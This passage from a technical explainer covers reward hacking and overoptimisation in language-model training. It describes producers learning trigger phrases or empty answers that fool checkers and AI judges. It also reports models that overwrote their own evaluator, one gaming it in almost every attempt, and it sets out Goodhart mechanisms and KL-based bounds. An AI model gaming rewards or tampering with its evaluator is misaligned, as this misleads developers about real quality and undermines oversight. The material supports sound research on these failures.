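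The same overall pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, different random seeds and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the effect of a given error can depend on the model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, tolerating near misses caused a collapse unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to encourage improvement.

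Errors can also interact. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly" but failed every answer in English, the Qwen model again switched to Chinese. This kept it from using the English trigger, and the errors only delayed its training. The OLMo model collapsed under the same combination.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues measure whether outputs containing a trigger are better or worse than average. They take the set S_t of outputs that contain the trigger t, calculate the advantage A* that each would receive from a perfect checker, and average the results:

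C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in S_t

They define the trigger's conditional advantage as the average A* of the answers that contain it. In the example with eight answers, A* is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. If the trigger appears only in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −1. If it also appears in three correct answers, the average rises to (3 − 2)/5, or +0.2.

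The researchers then tested many triggers on OLMo. They collected 10,240 answers from the untrained model and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in between 5% and 15% of them. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a checker that passed any answer containing a different one of these phrases. Four examples show the main patterns:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model learned |
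|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the sums without the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase while solving the sums |

Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start and had little effect if they were rare. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau however common they were at the start, because training made them more common along with correct answers.

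The phrase "let me verify" died out even though every answer containing it passed the checker. Competition between the two kinds of rewarded answer may explain this. Correct answers were more common than answers with the phrase, and most did not contain it, so they could spread faster. As they spread, the average reward rose, and passing the checker brought a smaller advantage.

Conditional advantage and starting frequency are better treated as separate factors. The frequency helps determine whether a trigger spreads, and the conditional advantage indicates whether its spread will cause a collapse or only a plateau. Gupta and Joshi instead say that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two, but the four examples do not fit that rule. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by", which ends with a reward of 0.02, −0.008 for "let me verify" (0.89), +0.011 for "add the first" (0.72)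 and +0.033 for "to the result" (0.68).

The trigger's effect also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" secured a pass only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and the Qwen model began to deteriorate but started recovering after about step 100. At 50%, training was almost normal. An answer that passes half the time earns 0.5 on average, so once the producer gets more than half of its answers right, using the trigger earns less than the group's average and training begins to discourage it. A trigger that always works never falls below the average.

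### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Rewards often allow for degrees of quality, and then a wrong reward can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. Their analysis covers policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO and PPO. In the simplest case, where making one output more likely does not directly favour any similar output, the score that determines an output's probability grows at the rate

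π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the current probability of the output y, r(y) is its proxy reward, and V is the average proxy reward. A common output with a fairly good reward can therefore grow faster than a rare output with an excellent one.

The most obvious harmful error gives a bad output a higher reward than the best output, so training for reward favors the bad output. A smaller error can also do harm if it raises a bad output's reward above the average and the producer writes that output more often than the best one. Training will then move towards the bad output first and may stay there for a long time.

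An error in an output's reward is usually harmless if the reward stays below the average at the start of training, because training will suppress the output anyway. The exception is when the output is actually among the best. An error is also harmless if the starting model hardly ever produces the output. Shang and colleagues prove this only for a limited training time, and the output's maximum allowed starting probability shrinks exponentially as that time increases.

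Errors can be helpful because rewarding a mediocre output can slow the learning of a better one. Suppose the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and everything else earns −1. If the best output has a starting probability of 1% and the mediocre one 20%, the average reward is −0.62. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one, which is about 17 times as high. Once the mediocre output dominates, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the best output grows slowly because it is rare and only slightly better than average. If the overseer had wrongly given the mediocre output −1, training would have moved straight towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

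They confirmed this in simulations and then looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two extra instructions, such as to start the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave a point only if the model followed both. When the model started out much better at one instruction, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, while it learned both with the stricter reward. But in some cases with a similar imbalance, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even when the stricter reward failed.

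The proofs assume a single prompt, a much simpler model than a neural network, and exact knowledge of how each change would affect the average reward. Shang and colleagues therefore tested whether their classification helps developers choose a reward model in practice. They trained four language models, each with 13 different reward models, and compared ways of predicting which reward model would work best. Accuracy scores that ignored some probably harmless errors usually predicted this better than ordinary accuracy scores, but their correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to errors on improbable outputs did not consistently help. The classification explains how errors can differ in their effects, but developers cannot yet use it to predict those effects reliably.

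### Errors that nobody planted

Producers also find errors that researchers did not introduce. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an AI judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers to maths problems. Training collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, mostly because the producer had learned to submit empty answers, which the judge approved. This behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. Training followed the same course in the run where nearly every output became "Thought Process:", except that this phrase triggered the judge's error instead of an empty answer.

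Some methods use no outside overseer and reward a model for its confidence in its own output. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that one model trained this way repeated the word "Understanding", and another repeated "Simplify the next fraction" until it reached the length limit. Repetition probably scores well because the next word in repetitive text is easy to predict.

Another method treats the most common answer in a group as the correct one. When that answer is wrong, training makes it even more common. In one run described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the proxy reward kept rising.

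A model can discover an error even when the checker is a deterministic program. One checker in the survey was meant to test whether a model had found a logical rule, but it checked only the labels the rule gave to particular examples. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. The proxy reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps.

But training does not reinforce every flaw. In another study, researchers trained a model on MBPP with its original, incomplete tests. The faulty tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly affected accuracy on other tests, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. This is probably because the missing tests differ from task to task, so no single strategy would exploit them all.

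### What decides whether a producer finds an error

First, the starting model must sometimes produce the trigger. In Rad and colleagues' model, training changes how common each kind of answer is but cannot create one whose probability is zero. In practice, a very small probability has much the same effect. The arithmetic models wrote 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in total. A trigger with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer would probably never have appeared unless other changes during training had made it more likely.

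Training before reinforcement learning can teach a model to game the reward. In an experiment from the survey, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which gamed the reward. Once reinforcement learning started, two of the six began gaming the reward within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to game the reward, but their true reward only levelled off. The sample is too small to show that the examples made gaming more common, but gaming had worse consequences in the models that saw them. Llama-3.1-8B did little or no gaming even after seeing the examples, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

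Longer training gives the producer more chances to find a trigger and more time to reinforce it. When researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, producers exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps. The biases less closely tied to the task took longer to find. Gupta and Joshi also report that in Huang and colleagues' experiments with a fine-tuned judge, the proxy reward diverged from the true reward only near step 450, so anyone who had stopped at step 400 might have concluded that the judge was safe. Lv and colleagues also found that a reward model with 75% accuracy trained a language model almost as well as one with 85% accuracy, but those runs lasted only 200 steps, which is a reason for caution about the result.

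Each update reinforces a trigger more strongly when fewer of the other answers are correct. If one of eight answers contains the trigger and the other seven are wrong and fail, the triggered answer has an advantage of +2.65. If six of the other seven are correct, its advantage is only +0.38, a seventh as large. A trigger therefore spreads most easily on questions that the producer can rarely answer correctly without it.

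Models can also return to gaming an evaluator after early attempts fail, especially when reward is hard to earn honestly. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models' early attempts failed, so they went back to solving the problems. They later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. Phi-4-mini ended up gaming the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the programming problems.

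## How true quality rises and then falls under optimisation

When developers optimise a producer against a learned reward model, the true reward often rises for a while and then falls, even though the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call the falling stage overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it extensively, and later studies have reused much of its method.

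### A reference model in place of people

The main obstacle to measuring overoptimisation had been the cost of collecting the many human judgements that an accurate curve needs. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a producer against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The producer was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had already been trained on human demonstrations.

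One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the top-scoring answer under a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the reference model at 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 but the reference model at −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was about a pothole, which the reference model scored at 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

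### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measure how far optimisation has gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They set the starting model's average true reward to zero, so that R(d) is the gain or loss since then. For best-of-n selection, the curve that fits is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α controls the initial rise, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy, and the researchers fit them separately for each method.

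For best-of-n, they take the KL divergence to be exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, the upper bound given earlier. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.3. These values are only illustrative, but they show how the law works:

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
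| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 11.1 | 3.33 | 0 |

True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), or 1.67, with a gain of α²/(4β), or 0.83. The whole gain is gone at twice that distance, d = 3.33. Most of the benefit comes from the first few draws. Going from 10 draws to 43, where quality peaks, adds only 0.07, so a developer who stopped at 10 would lose little and stay well clear of the decline.

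Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 draws, and the law predicted the true reward well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

The horizontal axis treats an upper bound on the divergence as its exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the true divergence can be much smaller. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice, which requires n² times the probability of the most likely output to be far below 1. With 60,000 draws, every output would need a probability far below one in 3.6 billion,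 and an answer as short as "A sponge" is probably more common than that. The law still describes how true reward changes with n, but at the far end of the curve the producer may have moved less than the formula implies.

Under the reinforcement learning law, true quality declines more gently. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. The KL divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the law cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

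The evidence that true quality rises and then falls is much better than the evidence for either exact formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the reinforcement learning law on methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjust the producer directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without training a separate reward model. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as they allowed more divergence. With loose limits on divergence, it peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the training data. The law fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well.

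*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with a different kind of overseer. A model was trained against medical rubrics and tested separately on HealthBench-Hard. Its true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had slipped by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. The arithmetic models described earlier sometimes learned only late or levelled off. Wahi cites an analysis of selection methods in which true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions.

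### Why ordinary noise cannot turn the curve down

Strong optimisation selects for noise in the proxy, but the most familiar kind of noise only slows the rise in true reward, so it does not explain the fall.

Let X be an output's true reward and Z the overseer's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and that both follow a normal distribution. We want to know the average true reward of outputs whose proxy reward is some value c. For normal variables, this average lies on a straight line, and the slope of the line is the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance is just Var(X), and the variance of the sum is Var(X) + Var(Z). The result is

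E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Each additional unit of proxy reward therefore brings, on average, Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) units of true reward. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the slope is 0.8, and an output that scores 3 points above the mean is on average 2.4 points better. If the error has four times the variance, the slope is 0.2, and an output with the same score is on average only 0.6 points better. The proxy then greatly overstates the quality of the outputs it scores highest, but they are still the best choice available.

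The slope can never be negative, so with errors like these the true reward always rises along with the proxy reward. Similarly, when a checker gives a pass or fail instead of a graded score, random mistakes shrink the learning signal but don't reverse it, as long as the checker is better than chance. Gao and colleagues' curves do turn down, so they conclude that their proxies must have made another kind of error. These errors could still be independent of the true reward but have a heavier tail, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows can be enough to make the true reward fall, or they could depend on what the output is like.

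### Four ways a proxy can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. One, which they call *regressional*, comes from noise alone and is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

*Extremal* failures occur when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. This can happen because the proxy was a simplification that was adequate only over the ordinary range, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers. The producer may then write answers far longer than any in the training data, to a point where extra length no longer improves them. They mention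 seeing very long answers of this sort in other experiments.

In a *causal* failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

*Adversarial* failures involve another agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

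These mechanisms often occur together, and a case may be hard to classify. The case of the arithmetic model that learned to write "python" resembles that of the cobra breeders, because the reward itself created the incentive. It also resembles an extremal failure, because training pushed the model towards outputs that were rare at first. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" more narrowly, for a producer that actively manipulates its overseer, and they thought their models were too weak to do this. They warn that the fitted laws may not hold for models that can.

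"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the downturn in its curves mainly to extremal failure, and treats the fitted coefficient β as a rough measure of it. It attributes the initial slope, where true reward already rises more slowly than proxy reward, to regressional error. This interpretation is plausible and fits the finding that β shrinks as reward models get larger, since larger models should handle unfamiliar answers better. But it rests on the shape of the fitted curves, because the experiments did not separate the different kinds of error.

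### What moves the peak

Larger reward models are harder to overoptimise. When Gao and colleagues held the producer and the amount of data constant, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use a single α for all sizes and let only β vary. Developers can therefore estimate the peak true reward for a reward model from the results of others of different sizes.

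More data helps too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. Collecting more comparisons reduced the loss much more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever their size and training data. If this held generally, developers could judge a reward model without optimising anything against it, but later results are discouraging. Wang and colleagues report that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests than those that don't, but that the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a producer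 trains against them. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little relation between how accurately a DPO model's implied reward ranks pairs of answers and how good the model's own answers are.

Gao and colleagues compared producers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation. Its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same. They had expected the larger producer to overoptimise sooner. They note that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

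Rafailov and colleagues found a clear effect of model size, opposite to the one Gao and colleagues had expected. Their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it. The two studies may not conflict, because in DPO the producer's own probabilities define the reward. A smaller producer is therefore also a smaller reward model, and Gao and colleagues found small reward models the easiest to overoptimise. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

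In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty let the producer earn more proxy reward at a given divergence but no more true reward, so it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings, and newer evidence suggests that how developers apply the penalty matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that weakening the penalty in stages worked notably better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically updating the model from which the penalty measures distance worked better still. These variations should have made little difference if the penalty only set a stopping point. Some developers of large reasoning models have dropped the penalty altogether. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from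 Human Feedback* (2026) points out that even a well-chosen penalty leaves the errors in place, because the producer is still optimising the same faulty proxy over a smaller range of outputs.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run should postpone the fall. Suppose that developers cover a total distance d in k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

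R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final true reward. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their law without testing it, but Wang and colleagues report later work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains each round.

### Comparing methods by divergence

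KL divergence gives clean curves within one method, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to lower it. Best-of-n chooses among the starting model's outputs, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At a divergence where best-of-n is well past its peak, reinforcement learning may still be at an early stage.

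The divergence also includes changes unrelated to reward, like the stock phrase in the earlier example, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on behaviour but add little divergence. Gao and colleagues found the two methods easier to compare at equal proxy reward. On that basis, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and true reward at first but reached a higher peak in true reward.

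All of these results are limited by the reference model, which is itself a reward model trained on human judgements and has the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. If people reward answers that merely look good, the reference model will probably do so too, and a producer that exploits this will appear to be improving. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the mismatch between labels and human intentions. If quality were measured by what people really want, the decline could begin earlier than in their curves.

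### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have M comparisons and let the producer move K nats from the starting model, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

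The rule comes from a simple model of selection. Imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, whose standard deviation is σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. A producer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses and has to choose a relevant response with a high reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over choosing blindly is at most

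σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Either term can limit the gain. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and selecting it uses roughly log n nats, so a budget of K nats allows a gain of about σ√(2K). This matches the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, which is proportional to √KL. The data set the other limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so the producer can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when both budgets are large, by comparing every pair within a small set of responses.

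Under this rule, the bound rises very slowly as data is added. If every response is relevant (p = 1) and K is not the limit, the bound is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, a 37% increase for 500 times as much data. Doubling the bound for 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The data came from 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of responses for each. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The pattern also held for the larger proxies,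 for labels with realistic noise and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses.

The experiment gives strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence that they follow √log M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better than √log M did. The two are hard to tell apart because, over this range of M, they are nearly linear functions of each other. With noise-free labels, the tests did favour √log M for both larger proxies.

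Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow in line with log(pM), which is near log M if p is not too small. That would be about 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. Less optimisation would waste the data, and more would risk overoptimisation. This advice is less well supported than the rule, because the fits concern the peak's height, not its location. The experiment's 8,192 draws correspond to 8.0 nats, so it never reached the recommended budget for the largest dataset unless p is about 1% or less. The advice also gives every reward model trained on the same data the same budget, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the curve depends on the reward model's size.

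The theory's assumptions are a larger concern. It assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which was not quite true for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, but the rule fitted anyway, so this may matter little. The assumption that the rewards of different responses are independent matters more, because it implies that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Yet the experiment tested the proxies on new prompts and responses, where they could succeed only by generalising from features that good answers share. The theory accounts for this only through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well the data carries over between prompts.

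Generalising from shared features also gives a reward model systematic errors, such as scoring longer responses too highly, which the theory does not model. In its constructions, the proxy reward of a response is the average true reward that the comparisons imply. This proxy may be uncertain but is never biased, so the expected true reward of whatever the producer selects equals its expected proxy reward. Optimising harder therefore never lowers the expected true reward, although it brings no further gain beyond log M.

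The upper bound does not depend on how developers fit the proxy, so within the model it also limits what a biased proxy can achieve. But we can't work out from the bound how far below it a biased proxy will end up. More data won't necessarily help, because M is the number of comparisons, whatever their quality, and new comparisons repeat any bias of the people or models that supply them.

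## What limits on optimisation can and cannot guarantee

Developers who know that a proxy has systematic errors can still limit how far they optimise it. They usually do this by keeping the producer close to its starting model, hoping that the overseer judges that model's typical outputs well. How much this protects them depends on how large the overseer's errors can be and how often the starting model triggers them.

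### Why no useful proxy is safe without a limit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a proxy could be safe to optimise without limit. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy (a complete way for the producer to behave) to another could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth more. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, provided that the robot always cleans the same set of rooms.

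That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. On average it earns 1.2 points of true reward and 0.8 of proxy reward. If it switches to always cleaning just the attic, it earns 1 point of each, which raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies with close to the maximum proxy reward does not remove this limit. Language models choose their words at random, so the theorem's assumption that policies can be random fits them.

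The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, where a non-constant, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem. The original version included lists of two policies, where it fails because any proxy that distinguishes the two must rank them either correctly or in reverse. The corrected theorem doesn't provide a way to find a suitable proxy without knowing the true reward.

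Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move between them. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect guarantee, but it does not show how much harm a given limit on optimisation would allow.

### How much error a KL budget allows

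As before, let Z be the overseer's error on an output, so that the average of Z is the proxy gap. Suppose developers allow the producer π a KL divergence of at most K nats from the starting model π_ref. A standard result called the entropy inequality then holds for any function f of the output:

E_π[f] ≤ K + log E_ref[exp(f)]

Choose f = t(Z − E_ref[Z]), where t is any positive number. The error is called sub-Gaussian with scale σ if the logarithm on the right is never more than t²σ²/2. Roughly, this means that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Dividing by t gives

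E_π[Z] − E_ref[Z] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so we can use the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The result is

E_π[Z] − E_ref[Z] ≤ σ√(2K)

Aouad and colleagues use the same argument to limit the gain in true reward. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves a bound of this form for any reward that is sub-Gaussian under the starting model. Applied to the error, the bound limits how much the proxy gap can grow, whether or not the error is independent of the true reward.

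Developers could use the bound as a test. If σ is 0.5 and the budget is 2 nats, the gap can grow by at most 1. A rise of 1.5 in the proxy reward would prove that the true reward had risen by at least 0.5. If the proxy reward rose by only 0.8, the true reward might have fallen by as much as 0.2.

In one case the bound guarantees improvement at every budget. If the proxy reward is normally distributed under the starting model, with standard deviation s, the best producer within the budget raises it by exactly s√(2K). The true reward then rises by at least (s − σ)√(2K), which is positive whenever σ, the scale of the errors, is smaller than s. Gao and colleagues' curves turned down, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiments.

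The hardest condition for developers to check will be that the error is sub-Gaussian. It concerns outputs far rarer than any that a sample is likely to contain, so developers cannot use the standard deviation of a few thousand measured errors as σ. Mroueh also considers somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, for which the argument gives a limit of σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how much heavier the tail is. The second term grows in proportion to the budget, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two.

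Developers can avoid the problem by using bounded rewards. An error that always lies within an interval of width M is sub-Gaussian with a scale of at most M/2, so the gap can grow by at most M√(K/2). Wahi derives the same limit by another route. Applying the limit requires measuring only the KL divergence K, but the limit is weak. When both rewards are 0 or 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so M is 2. At a KL divergence of just half a nat, the limit already equals 1, the largest gap possible.

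The same inequality also applies to the true reward. If that reward lies between 0 and 1, a producer within K nats of the starting model can be worse than that model by at most √(K/2), whatever the overseer does. A limit of 0.02 nats caps both the loss and any improvement at 0.1, so this guarantee works by preventing the producer from changing much.

### Rare errors of enormous size

If the error is not sub-Gaussian, a KL budget may not limit how much the average error can grow. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

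Their first theorem covers a reward that is heavy-tailed under the starting model. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some producer within the budget has an average reward above the target. One such producer raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward. Each of these outputs has a reward above t, so together they add at least about c to the average. If their probability under the starting model was q, the KL divergence from that model is about (c/t) · log(c/(tq)) nats. With heavy tails, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

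For example, suppose that the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³. Raising the total probability of outputs with rewards above 1,000 to 1% increases the average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the total probability of outputs with rewards above one million to 0.001% also increases the average by at least about 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

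If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average. The proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high while the producer is no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. For a given KL budget, the average error stays bounded, and it returns to its starting value as the budget shrinks to zero. If the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues find a similar division when a system selects outputs whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value when the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and grows without limit when they are sufficiently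 light-tailed.

A single faulty output is enough to show the difference. Suppose that the overseer judges every output correctly except one, which has a starting probability q of one in a million and an error of 10,000. The standard deviation of the error is 10,000 × √0.000001, or 10. Training raises the probability of this output to α = one in a thousand and leaves the other outputs in proportion. The cost is

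α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.006 nats

The change adds about 10,000 × 0.001, or 10, to the average proxy reward. If the errors had been normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a change of 0.006 nats could have added at most about 1.1. A developer who checked 10,000 of the starting model's outputs would have a 99% chance of missing the faulty output, and would then conclude that the overseer made no errors.

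The harm at this point is small, because only one output in a thousand has changed. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation has not improved the true reward, which need not have fallen below its starting level. But developers who relied on the proxy reward would believe they had a much better producer.

### When errors depend on quality

The theorem about heavy tails and small KL budgets holds even if the error depends on the true reward. The results for selection above a threshold assume that the two are independent, and so does the promise of unlimited improvement under a weaker KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the overseer scores most outputs perfectly. When the true reward is between −1 and 1, however, the overseer adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The noise is light-tailed, and it averages zero at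 every level of quality. Yet extremely high scores nearly always come from the noisy range, so selecting for them cannot improve the true reward indefinitely. (The paper gives its limiting average as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy range, but the conclusion is the same.)

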